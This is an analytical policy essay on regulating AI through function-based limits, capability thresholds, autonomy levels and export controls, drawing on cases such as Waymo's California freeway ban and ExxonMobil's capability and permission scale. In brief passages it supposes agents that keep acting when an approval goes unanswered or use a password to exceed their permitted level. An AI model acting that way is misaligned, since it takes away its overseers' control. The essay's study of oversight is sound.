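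In biology, governments can place checks downstream of the model. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, describe a "risk chain" that runs from a harmful intention to an idea, then to biological data, a live organism and finally its release. A model can help with the early steps on a screen. But turning data into an organism takes materials and a laboratory, and governments can screen orders, license researchers and secure the premises. Wang and colleagues also warn that AI could erode these barriers by merging steps, finding substitutes for controlled materials or cutting the time and cost. A government that relies on these barriers would have to keep checking that they still work.

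*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, extends the case to governments. Controls on nuclear weapons could target enriched uranium, which is hard to make or replace. They argue that AI has no equivalent and that models anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best ones. They would invest instead in *resilience*, the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. For years, automated tools have found software flaws faster than any person, and free access to those tools has mainly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than intruders do.

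Kapoor and Narayanan concede that schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies are poorly defended, and that the transition to stronger AI may not be smooth. This is a serious gap, because a hospital with two IT staff can't install patches as fast as a strong model can find flaws. Point-of-use defence also needs a defender who is present when the harm occurs. When somebody pieces together a person's purchased location data, that person doesn't know there is anything to defend against.

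Narayanan and Kapoor accept limits in the model for outputs that are harmful however they are used, such as sexual images of children. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe replied to their 2024 essay that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that no blanket rule can decide between them. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, and differ mainly over how many harms leave time to defend against them after the model has answered.

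### The same job under another description

Rules that name a technique are particularly easy to sidestep. Wang and colleagues cite European legislation on genetically modified crops, which targeted plants altered with recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which the rule did not cover. These methods cause random mutations and can produce crops with similar commercial traits, though the crops may be no safer.

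Governments exploit wording too. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a study of how rules for new technologies fail, describes how the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1967 not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so it was technically never in orbit. In 1979, the Soviets agreed to a ban that covered such missiles.

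Wang and colleagues draw a lesson from the crops that favours function-based limits. A rule about the outcome would have covered both ways of altering a plant, so they argue that regulators should specify uses and consequences rather than techniques. This is the best objection to the premise about redescription. For example, a ban on breaking into other people's computers covers every method, including those not yet invented.

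A rule broad enough to leave no gaps tends to catch work it was meant to permit. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding one's authorised access. Read literally, that could cover sharing a password with a spouse or checking social media at work against an employer's policy. Courts eventually narrowed the meaning, after prosecutors had brought several cases of this sort. Judges could do that because they had the facts of each case and months to consider them. A filter that screens requests to a coding agent has to allow or block each one within seconds, usually before there is any outcome to show whether the request was harmful.

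### Whether longer jobs make it worse

When a model only answers single questions, its user has to combine the answers, which takes skill. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* identifies such aggregation as the main risk of general consumer models, because one conversation can supply code, specifications and diagrams that would otherwise take much longer to assemble. An agent that works for hours can also do the assembling. Its user may give one short instruction, and a reviewer then has to interpret thousands of small steps, most of them ordinary.

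However, a longer job also gives a reviewer more evidence. A model that writes one email has no access to the page behind the link, but an agent that runs a whole phishing campaign must also handle that page. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly think it is much easier to judge a user's account after hundreds of queries than to judge each query alone, especially once investigators have an attack to compare with the account's history.

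A series of requests can help identify an intruder only if intruders are more likely than maintainers to make them. Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask about a certain bug is an intruder, the rest are maintainers, and an intruder is twice as likely as a maintainer to make each request. After one request, the chance that the user is an intruder is 0.2%. After ten, if each is independent evidence, the odds have doubled ten times and the chance is about 51%. But if maintainers are just as likely to make every request, the chance stays at 0.1% however many requests the user makes.

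Longer jobs weaken a limit only if their extra steps look the same whoever is asking. That may be true of much software work, but it is less likely when the agent has to be told whose computer it is working on. A company that closed every account it suspected with 51% confidence would shut out a maintainer about half the time. It could instead ask for proof of identity or pass the case to a person. The company also needs to see the work, which it can't do when somebody runs a downloaded model on their own machine. Of the five premises, this one has the weakest general support, and it needs separate evidence for each function.

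### Capability thresholds under the same test

A capability threshold doesn't depend on anyone's purpose, so hiding a motive or redescribing a task doesn't get around it. Its typical fault is *overbreadth*, meaning it restricts permitted work, such as the web shop's repair, along with forbidden work.

The US government restricted all uses of two models in 2026 because of their abilities, though it was not applying a written threshold. According to Lawfare, the Trump administration banned worldwide access to Mythos and barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model for fear of similar cyber risks, then lifted both restrictions at the end of June.

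Critics objected that the restrictions also affected people whose work was permitted. Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, argues that tight release rules and the downgrading of security questions also hold back start-ups and independent researchers who work for defenders. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls the restrictions excessive and warns that they concentrate control over AI in a few companies. Aspen Digital objects that the government prioritized restricting models over helping critical infrastructure defend itself. A government could in principle do both, so these arguments are as much about priorities as about thresholds.

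The harm from an overbroad limit depends on what legitimate users lose. A model can't tell whether the person in a requested nude image has consented, so many developers block all such images. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is worthwhile, but they would not accept a ban on writing emails for the same reason. Similarly, a threshold that takes a model off the market deprives customers of all its uses, while one that only requires the company to guard the model's weights against theft affects them very little.

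A threshold also becomes less useful as competitors catch up. If only one model in ten has passed it, a regulator knows where to look. Once all ten have, restricting any one of them just sends users to the other nine. OODA Loop's *Why Blocking AI Models Won't Stop the Cyber Threats They Create* argues that controls on Mythos and Fable could only be temporary. It cites OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was close behind, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Ji and Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, likewise describe blocking individual releases as a quick fix. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that a short delay can still be valuable if defenders use it to find and patch flaws.

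A threshold can still serve its purpose when every leading model exceeds it. If the purpose is to make companies protect any model that could help with a biological weapon, and all the leading models could, the rule should apply to all of them. The threshold has failed only if it was meant to pick out a few exceptional models or to keep a rare ability out of the wrong hands.

Wang and colleagues generally prefer to regulate uses, but they accept rules triggered by a model's technical properties when three conditions hold: a rule about uses is impractical; the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits outweigh the damage to legitimate work. Help with biological weapons is a likely candidate for such a rule, because acting after an outbreak would be too late.

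### Rules that lose touch with their purpose

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* offers a way to compare the two kinds of failure. Lawmakers often can't write their real aim into a rule, so they use a proxy. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example was a rule against vehicles in a park. If the rule's aim is to keep diesel fumes away from visitors, it is *over-inclusive*, because it also bans electric cars. If the aim is to stop loud music, it is *under-inclusive*, because people can carry speakers in by hand. A rule is *misspecified* when its proxy no longer serves the aim, often because technology has changed.

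A function-based limit on a general-purpose model tends to cover too little over time. A limit meant to prevent break-ins, for example, may restrict only requests that fit a certain description. As models learn to do more with ordinary-looking requests, more of the help that could enable a break-in falls outside that description. Something similar happened with the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which put royalties on digital recording equipment but excluded recordings on computer hard drives from its definition of digital recordings. The law did not cover MP3 players, which copied music from hard drives, and it was obsolete in less than six years.

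Capability thresholds usually cover too much from the start. The definition of an autonomous vehicle in Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars, for example, included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal and replace it. Thresholds can also go out of date. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. By the end of 2000 it had raised the limit six times, to 85,000 million, roughly doubling it every year. By then, buyers could get the same power by linking cheap unrestricted machines.

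The two failures need different repairs. A legislature that has set a threshold too low can raise it and require a yearly review to keep it current. A clause stating the rule's purpose would help a court interpret either kind of rule. But better drafting can't repair a function-based limit if the enforcer can't observe the fact the rule depends on. That repair requires new information, such as proof of who owns a computer, or a different place to apply the limit.

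Some thresholds predict harm better than others. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) points out that doctors successfully use a threshold for low birth weight because birth weight is closely related to an infant's risk. Training compute is not so closely related to a model's danger. Cohere develops AI models and so has an interest in light regulation, but the comparison is fair. Testing whether a model can break into a network measures the danger more directly, though it can't show who will use the model or why.

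### When the argument goes through

The argument against function-based limits is strongest when four conditions all hold. First, nobody can remove the forbidden skill without making the model worse at permitted work. Second, permitted and forbidden requests look alike, even to someone who can see the user's whole history. Third, the harm can occur without the cooperation of a bank, pharmacy, supplier or other outsider. Fourth, the harm is too severe, or too hard to trace, for the threat of punishment to be enough. Speeding up the training of a stronger model inside an AI company comes close to meeting all four, because the company may be the only party that can see it happening and the same engineering also makes its permitted products cheaper to run.

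If one of these conditions is missing, some limit can usually still work, though perhaps in a different place. A bank can enforce a ban on payments by an agent without knowing anything about the model. A clinic can keep a medical system to its licensed tasks because the clinic could lose its licence if it didn't. A developer can block all output of a forbidden kind, whatever its purpose, if permitted users hardly need it.

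The break-in falls between these cases. The search for a bug looks the same whether the maintainer or a stranger asks for it, so a limit on searching will either let intruders through or obstruct the people who write patches. A limit on attacking a machine without its owner's consent is easier to enforce, because the agent has to connect to a particular computer and somebody can check whose it is. The stranger might still take what the agent found and carry out the attack without the agent. The target is then protected only if its owner has installed the patch.

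## What autonomy levels attach to: a system, a task or a permission

A rule can limit how much of a job an AI system does without a person, rather than forbid the job entirely. Such rules often use numbered autonomy levels, like the ones for self-driving cars. Depending on the scale, a level may describe one part of a job, one set of conditions, what a system is able to do, or what somebody has decided to let it do. A rule such as "nothing above level 3" can therefore mean very different things, and under some of these meanings a better model changes level without anyone deciding that it should.

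### A level for each part of a job

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remote-controlled undersea machines, proposed a single scale of ten levels of automation. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a more detailed alternative, with separate levels for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, so one system can have four different levels.

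The coding agent that repairs the web shop might read the error logs and work out by itself why the test fails, then suggest three possible fixes and leave the owner to choose one and put it live. The agent has a high level of autonomy for gathering and analysing information, a medium level for choosing and a low level for acting. An average of the four would hide the fact that the website doesn't change until the owner puts a fix live.

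Someone who wants to prevent break-ins could use the same division to restrict only the last step, since patching and breaking in require the same search. But control over the last step is less useful if the agent did all the earlier ones. If it has misunderstood the fault, all three fixes will be wrong, and an owner who hasn't read the logs may not notice. The Pentagon's Maven system has the same weakness, because the person who approves a target often depends on the software's search and analysis. Parasuraman and colleagues judge a design first by its effects on the people who work with it, then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes.

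### Driving levels and California's freeway bar

The best-known scale is J3016, published by the engineering body SAE. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises its six levels. At level 0 a person does all the driving. Level 1 adds one automated aid, and level 2 combines several while the driver stays engaged. At level 3 the car does all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. Level 4 needs no driver under specific conditions, and level 5 needs none anywhere.

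An SAE level belongs to a driving feature, so one car can have a level 3 feature for traffic jams and a level 2 feature for other roads. The manufacturer also states the conditions in which each feature works, such as types of road, speeds and weather. A taxi that drives itself around one sunny suburb and one that does so around a whole city can both be at level 4, so a regulator can learn from the level who has to drive, but not where the car can go.

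California recently restricted where Waymo's driverless taxis may go. On 11 November 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from all California freeways, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another had apparently tried to get past a highway patrol traffic break. The department called the repeated entries into construction zones an "imminent hazard". It had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May, but the corrective steps taken then were evidently not enough.

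The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways by adding a condition to its permit, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The order applied only in California, though Waymo also stopped freeway rides elsewhere. Its cars could still use city streets (Inquisitr, *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets*, 2026). The bar covers driverless cars, and Waymo planned to continue testing with trained specialists (EconoTimes, *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*, 2026).

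The freeway ban restricts a broad ability, driving, according to where the car uses it. It should be easy to enforce, because freeways have marked entrances, the car can track its position and a single permit holder is responsible for the whole fleet. It matches the hazard only roughly, since most miles of freeway have no roadworks and many city streets do, though higher freeway speeds may justify the difference. A ban on entering construction zones would have matched the hazard better, but the original problem was that the cars failed to stay out of them. A limit by setting works only if the system, or someone supervising it, can reliably detect where the setting begins.

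The restriction will last until Waymo shows the department that it has fixed the fault. The department can then lift the restriction without rewriting any definition, but it has to judge whether the cars have improved, and it has had to step in twice in six months.

### Why the Defense Science Board rejected single levels

The Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US defence secretary independent advice, looked at many Pentagon-funded studies of autonomy levels. Its 2012 report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, calls such levels "counter-productive" and recommends abandoning them, although the board thought that the armed forces used too little autonomy.

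Its main objection was that a vehicle doesn't stay at one autonomy level for a whole mission, or even have one level at a given moment. Suppose a drone follows a planned route by itself while an operator chooses where to point its camera. The drone is highly autonomous in flying but hardly autonomous in observing. If it loses radio contact and flies home automatically, the division of work between drone and operator changes, although nobody has altered the drone.

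The board also thought that levels drew attention to the computer and away from the work it shared with its operator. Programmes that used the levels as a development plan had added automatic functions one by one. The resulting systems handled expected situations well but surprises badly, and some needed more staff than before.

Instead of levels, the board wanted designers to state which mental tasks belong to the person and which to the computer, for each phase of a mission and each rank from vehicle operator to mission commander. Weapons policy does something similar on a smaller scale when it singles out the critical functions of selecting and attacking a target. A full allocation is much longer than a single number, so it suits engineers better than legislators. But unlike a label such as "level 3", it can be compared with the actual system line by line by an inspector.

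### Scales for AI agents

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of ways to evaluate agents, sort autonomy scales by whether they measure the agent's performance, the agent's role or the user's role. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, chose the user's role. They define autonomy as how far developers design an agent to work without its user, and they name each level after what the user does. Applied to the shop's repair, the five levels would look like this:

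- **Operator:** the owner does the work, and the agent suggests code on request.
- **Collaborator:** they divide the work, and the owner can take over the agent's share at any time.
- **Consultant:** the agent plans and writes the fix, asking for the owner's views as it goes.
- **Approver:** the agent interrupts only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants consent for a consequential step.
- **Observer:** the owner can read the log and press an emergency stop.

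The model, its tools and the computer stay the same at all five levels, so Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice.

Feng and colleagues also warn that approvers may stop reading what they approve, and they criticise safety frameworks that test only whether a model can finish a dangerous task by itself. They argue that an agent that needs just one simple approval from its user is about as risky as one that needs none. This is a fair objection to OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, which depends partly on a model working unaided, because a user who wants the attack to succeed will approve it. The user's role is useful for judging the risk of accidents, where the user wants to catch mistakes, but reveals very little about the risk of misuse.

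To measure an agent's autonomy level, Feng and colleagues suggest running it without help, then adding approvals, advice and finally shared work until it succeeds often enough. The least help it needs determines its level. This test would reveal an agent that asks for permission but carries on when nobody answers. But it can't distinguish an agent that stops to ask from one that can't do the job, because both fail when they run alone.

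Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the driving levels to agents in general, from A.0 (no autonomy) to A.5 (full autonomy), and separately rate an agent's efficacy, goal complexity and generality. *Efficacy* depends on both how much an agent can change and how serious the consequences are in the setting where it works. They give the Go-playing program AlphaGo and an early tool-using version of Claude the same autonomy level, A.3. They rate AlphaGo's efficacy E.1 because it can affect only a game, and Claude's E.3 because it could operate a computer.

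The efficacy rating can change while the model stays the same. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, a coding agent able to make substantial, lasting changes would rate E.2 in a simulation, E.3 if a person had to carry out its proposals, and E.4 if it controlled physical equipment directly. They offer these numbers only as a rough guide, but a rule based only on autonomy would treat all three cases alike.

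Some scales count a particular skill as autonomy, so an agent that lacks the skill can rate low even if it acts alone. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses a scale by Mirsky on which a level 3 agent must notice when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a person. The agents in that study sent emails, ran commands and managed files by themselves, but they rated only level 2 because they couldn't reliably recognise when to hand over control. A law that required close supervision only from level 3 upwards would exempt such agents.

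### The hardest task an agent can finish

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, define autonomy purely by performance. They measure a task's complexity by counting the smallest meaningful steps in records of agents' work. An agent's level is then

autonomy = the largest k for which SR(k) ≥ H,

where SR(k) is its success rate on tasks of k steps and H is the success rate that the user requires. Suppose the coding agent completes 95% of one-step tasks, 90% of two-step tasks, 84% of three-step tasks and 70% of four-step tasks, and does worse on anything longer. Its level is 3 if the user requires 80% and 2 if the user requires 90%. Even this apparently objective scale depends on somebody's choice of how much failure to accept.

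The number of steps in a task is only an approximate measure of its difficulty. A language model asked to compare pairs of tasks from neighbouring levels rated the higher-level task as more complex 82.6% of the time. Agents' results varied by field and skill, so an agent has many autonomy levels rather than one. In software engineering, success fell sharply as tasks grew more complex, and agents were more autonomous in design work.

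The researchers advise splitting a job above the agent's level into simpler tasks. This is sensible for the user, but it weakens any limit based on the scale. If agents could work alone only on tasks of up to three steps, a user could divide a six-step job in two and stay within the rule. If its failures were independent, the agent in the example would complete both halves at the first attempt about 71% of the time (0.84 × 0.84). Splitting therefore makes the work reliable mainly when someone checks each half.

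Developers who rated their own agents also found large differences between tasks. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), nine contributors to an AI model used a five-level scale to rate how autonomously agents had worked on 11 kinds of development task. They rated running experiments and deploying the model at level 4, and designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms at level 2. The team concluded that separate levels for each task described the work better than a single overall level. Because the contributors were judging their own workflow, the exact ratings deserve less weight than the differences between tasks.

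### Capability levels and permission levels

In the ExxonMobil framework, Zheng and colleagues rate what a system can do from C1 to C5 and, on a separate scale, what it is permitted to do from A1 to A5. The permission level cannot exceed the capability level, so a C3 system can have permission up to A3.

| Level | What the system can do (C) | What the system may do (A) | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
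| 1 | Recognise patterns or return a result on request | One limited task each time someone calls it | Carry out the work, using the system as a tool |
| 2 | Reason well enough to advise | Give advice but take no action | Decide and act |
| 3 | Plan, use tools and complete a task that a person defines | Carry out work of several steps | Supervise, and approve any action that is not reversible or otherwise safeguarded |
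| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, even by irreversible actions | Set the goal and limits, and deal with exceptions |
| 5 | Run a whole operation, monitoring it and adapting | Make and carry out decisions within an authorised policy | Set the policy |

A reviewer first rates the system's capability, which sets the highest permission level it can be given. The reviewer then chooses a level at or below that cap, considering how much harm a mistake could do, whether people could reverse it, who would be accountable and what safeguards exist. If the risk is too high at one level, the reviewer tries a lower one. If it is too high even at A1, the company should redesign the system before using it. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to end up between A1 and A3.

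### One agent, a code repository and a chemical reactor

Zheng and colleagues contrast an agent that commits code (saves changes to a shared repository) with one that runs a chemical process. Suppose a chemical company considers using the same coding agent both to maintain the program that charts reactor temperatures and to write and run the commands that heat the reactor and open its valves. The agent can plan and finish open-ended work from a goal, so it rates C4, and its autonomy is capped at A4 in both jobs.

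The repository keeps every earlier version of the chart program, so if the agent commits a bad change, an engineer can restore the old code in a minute or so. The company could therefore choose A3 and let the agent commit changes without asking each time, as long as somebody supervises the work.

Engineers can't undo a command once it has overheated a batch of chemicals, so to run the reactor at A3, the agent would need an engineer to approve each command or a safeguard, such as an automatic shutdown, to limit the damage. If engineers couldn't check the commands properly in the time available, the company could drop to A2, where the agent recommends a temperature and an engineer sets it. At A1, the engineer would ask the agent only for single calculations. The agent stays at C4 in every case because these decisions don't change what it can do.

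The contrast depends on what happens after the commit. If new code goes live automatically and the altered chart hides a rise in temperature, an engineer can restore the chart but can't recover a batch ruined in the meantime. Similarly, withdrawing a published patch doesn't help once attackers have used it to find the bug. A reviewer who looks only at the repository will overestimate how reversible both actions are.

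ExxonMobil has deployed two systems below their caps. One finds and fills gaps in data from drilling sensors. It is rated C4 but runs at A3, because an uncontrolled repair job could corrupt data that other systems use. Zheng and colleagues also defend A3 because the repairs are reversible, though they warn that a bad repair could lower data quality unnoticed. That risk weakens their defence, since someone has to notice an error before reversing it.

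The other system helps engineers use about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It rates C3 but may only advise (A2), because a wrong conclusion could endanger people and the engineers have no independent record to check its answers against. These two cases show that a company can use the framework, but not that it prevents accidents, since Zheng and colleagues report no comparison with systems approved in another way.

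### What the separation solves, and what it leaves to the assessor

Separating the two scales prevents the common mistake of treating a better model as a reason for less supervision. If the chemical company replaces its agent's model and the agent rises from C3 to C4, its permission stays at A2 until somebody decides to raise it. The company can also reduce the agent's permission after an accident without retesting its abilities. Two managers who disagree about a deployment can see whether they disagree about what the agent can do or about what the plant can tolerate.

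But the cap becomes less useful as models improve. A C5 system can have any permission level, so its limit depends entirely on the reviewer's judgement of risk. The cap also guards against only one danger, an agent that is too weak for its job. AI companies' safety frameworks require stricter safeguards for more capable models, because the worry is misuse or sabotage, whereas at ExxonMobil a more capable system can be given more freedom. Both approaches are reasonable, but a law that used the C levels to control dangerous models would need to reverse their effect, so that higher levels meant tighter limits.

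Rating capability takes skill, particularly when several agents work together. In ExxonMobil's drilling-data system, each specialised agent rates C3, but together they can find, diagnose and repair a gap, which makes the whole system C4. An assessor who tested the agents one at a time would underestimate what the system could do if its controls failed.

Judging risk may be harder still, and two competent reviewers could well put the reactor job at different levels. Zheng and colleagues want different reviewers to reach the same conclusion about similar systems, but they leave studying how these judgements vary to future work. A company could start by having two reviewers assess the same fifty applications independently and counting how often they disagree.

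The process also relies on the honesty of the team that describes a system to the reviewer, and that team usually wants permission to use it. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government agency or a non-profit, should test agents and issue *autonomy certificates*. Each certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment, and would lapse if either changed. The chemical company couldn't move a certified agent from the chart program to the reactor without a new review. The outside body would still need access to the company's logs to see whether the engineers were really checking the agent's commands.

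Assigning a permission level does not by itself prevent an agent from exceeding it. An agent with A2 permission can still open a valve if it holds the password to the control system, so the company also needs technical limits on the agent's access.

Even then, the framework works only for an organisation that wants to avoid the harm. ExxonMobil doesn't want its pipelines corrupted, and a chemical company doesn't want its reactor to overheat. But the stranger who asks the coding agent to break into a computer system has no review board, and will give the agent as much autonomy as the job requires.

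## Export control lists: performance, design purpose and end use

A company's review board doesn't help when the person using an AI system intends harm, but a government can try to keep the technology from that person. Export controls require a seller to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments have applied them to computers and encryption for decades, long enough to see how well different kinds of limits work as technology changes.

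Most controls on *dual-use* items, which have both civilian and military uses, follow a common list agreed by the 42 states of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Each state writes the list into its own law. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps the list and issues export licences.

An item can need a licence because of its *performance*. The list sets a capability threshold, such as a number of calculations per second, and any item above it needs a licence regardless of who made it or what the buyer wants it for. An official can usually check an item's performance on its data sheet.

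An item can also need a licence because of its *design purpose*, if it was "specially designed" for a controlled function. Under the American definition, in force since 2013, an item qualifies if its development gave it the properties "peculiarly responsible" for a controlled function or level of performance. The definition excludes parts and software if documents from the time of development show that the developers were making something general-purpose, with no particular product in mind. It therefore tends to exclude technology like general-purpose AI models.

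An *end-use control* is a function-based limit. It can apply to any item, even an ordinary laptop, if the seller knows that the buyer will use it for a purpose such as building a missile. Even if the seller does not know this, the American government can require a licence for a particular sale by sending the company an "is informed" letter.

### Supercomputers and a limit that kept moving

The American export limit on computer speed rose from 195 million theoretical operations a second in 1991 to 1,500 million in 1994. From 1996 the United States set separate limits for civilian and military buyers in about 50 countries, including China, Russia and India.

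| Announced or in force | Civilian buyers (millions of operations a second) | Military buyers (millions of operations a second) |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| Early 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| Winter 2000–2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The 2002 limit was almost 1,000 times the 1991 limit. The government kept raising it because ordinary products kept reaching it. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop computer by surrounding it with tanks and boasting that the government classed it as a weapon.

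A 1997 law made it harder for export limits to keep up with faster computers by requiring the president to give Congress 180 days' notice before a higher limit took effect. If ordinary computers double in speed every 18 months, they become about 26% faster during that wait.

Raising the limit kept the list workable, but the machines this released from control were still just as useful to a weapons designer. The United States had built its first hydrogen bombs with computers far slower than the 1991 limit. By 2002, though, refusing a licence no longer kept a foreign laboratory from buying one of the released machines or assembling an equivalent from cheap parts. Officials had to keep raising the limit for it to separate exceptional computers from ordinary ones, and it never identified which computers were dangerous.

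The lower speed limit for military buyers made the rules depend on end use as well as speed, but the same computer can model groundwater or a warhead. In 1996 the American company Silicon Graphics sold four computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and in 2003 it pleaded guilty to breaking export law. By then the government had dropped the separate limits.

The unit of measurement also went out of date, and in 2006 BIS switched to *weighted teraflops*. A machine's score is the sum of its processors' peak speeds in trillions of operations a second, each multiplied by 0.9 for a vector processor (one built to work on long rows of numbers) or 0.3 for any other. A machine with 1,000 ordinary processors, each running at 0.2 trillion operations a second, scores 60. With vector processors of the same speed, it would score 180. The limit started at 0.75 and has since risen to 70, so only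 the vector machine would exceed it today.

Sellers can design products to stay under a published limit. In October 2022 the United States restricted AI chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the rate of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with the same computing speed but slower data exchange. A year later the United States dropped the data exchange limit, so the A800 needed a licence too. A company could similarly avoid a limit on training compute by stopping a training run just short of it.

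### Encryption and the "primary function" exclusion

Until 1996 the United States controlled most strong encryption as a munition. The Wassenaar list now controls ordinary secret-key encryption if its key is longer than 56 bits. A 56-bit key has about 7 × 10^16 possible values, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all, so nearly every modern product uses at least 128 bits. A 56-bit threshold alone would therefore cover web browsers, payment terminals and many household appliances.

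In 2009 the Wassenaar states agreed to exclude products from the encryption controls if their *primary function* is something other than information security, computing, networking, or sending and storing information, and the encryption only supports that function. They did this rather than keep raising the control threshold as the technology improved. They later rewrote the exclusion as a list of what is controlled, with much the same result. A washing machine that encrypts its messages to a phone app is therefore not controlled, while a device that encrypts a company's network traffic is. Phones don't qualify for the exclusion because their main functions are computing and communication, but under a separate exemption for mass-market products, most don't need individual licences.

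This function-based limit has worked well. An official can see what a washing machine is for, and its owner can't easily use its encryption to protect an army's radio messages. The exclusion would work badly for the coding agent. Its primary function is programming, so exploit-writing would look incidental, and the exclusion would exempt from export controls an agent that writes exploits whenever a user asks.

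The encryption rule avoids this problem for general-purpose machines by listing computing as a function that does not qualify for the exclusion. An equivalent rule for AI would control every general-purpose model except those that anyone can buy. But a mass-market exemption is based on the assumption that wide sale makes control pointless. That assumption fails when a company runs a model on its own computers, because the company can serve millions of customers and still cut them all off.

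Publication also weakened the encryption controls. In 1995 MIT Press printed the source code of PGP, an email encryption program, as a book. American law did not restrict the export of printed books, so volunteers abroad could legally obtain the pages, scan them and rebuild the program.

### Intrusion software and the researchers it caught

In December 2013 the Wassenaar states added controls aimed at companies that sold spying tools to repressive governments. The states defined *intrusion software* as software specially designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections. To meet the definition, the software must also extract or change data, or divert a program from its normal path to run someone else's instructions.

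The states controlled systems specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They didn't control the software itself, which would have made a traveller with an infected laptop an exporter. The controls were broader than they seemed. An exploit that proves a memory bug is real also defeats protections and makes a program run instructions supplied from outside, as intrusion software does. A researcher who explained such an exploit to a foreign manufacturer could be exporting technology for developing intrusion software. Commercial penetration testing tools could also be covered, because they generate and deliver exploits.

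When BIS proposed to adopt the controls in 2015, Google warned that it might need thousands of licences just to deal with bugs. That year, HP withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complications. Contestants demonstrated exploits for prize money, and the phones' makers then received the details so they could fix the flaws. BIS did not adopt its proposal, and the United States went back to the other states to renegotiate.

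In December 2017 the states exempted technology exchanged for *vulnerability disclosure* or *cyber incident response*. Vulnerability disclosure includes identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it and analysing it with them. The states also narrowed "operate" and "communicate with" to "command and control", and excluded tools that only install updates and do so with the owner's permission.

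The exemption protects a maintainer who sends a working exploit to a colleague abroad so that they can fix the library, but not a stranger who sends the identical file to a criminal partner. Design purpose couldn't separate the two cases, so the negotiators added a test of who receives the information and why. The test works fairly well between researchers and manufacturers who know each other and keep their emails. The American version took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original entry. It includes an exception that a seller cannot use if it knows the buyer will attack systems without their owner's authorisation.

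The remaining part of the control is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits, so it could argue that it did not specially design the model to generate intrusion software. The design test would more easily cover a much weaker tool made only for that job, because the more capable model also has other uses.

### A narrow entry for satellite images

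In January 2020 BIS used a design-purpose entry for AI. It required a licence to send certain software for analysing geospatial images, such as satellite photographs, to any country except Canada. The software had to be specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a kind of image-recognition system, and had to do all of the following:

- let a user mark objects such as vehicles or houses through a graphical interface
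- reduce differences in the marked examples' scale, colour and rotation
- train the network on examples with and without the object
- use the trained network to find the object by matching its rotational pattern.

The narrow wording excluded almost all other image software. It didn't cover a photo app that recognises cats or a general library for training neural networks. A developer could tell from the four conditions whether to apply for a licence, without guessing at the buyer's motives.

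But the entry described only one way of doing the job. A general-purpose model that can already recognise trucks in an aerial photograph doesn't need marked examples or a separately trained network, so it could do the analyst's work without meeting the description. The coding agent could also write a program that met all four conditions on request. BIS had put the software in a temporary holding category, which is useful when technology changes quickly, but renewing an entry each year does not help if its description no longer fits the best tools.

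### Model weights above 10^26 operations

In January 2025 the Biden administration turned to training compute as a proxy for performance. Its *AI Diffusion Rule* required a licence worldwide to transfer the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Biden's 2023 order on reporting. The rule exempted many transfers by companies from the United States and certain allies. It did not cover models with published weights, or closed models weaker than the best published one. The limit would therefore have risen as open models improved, without a new rule each time.

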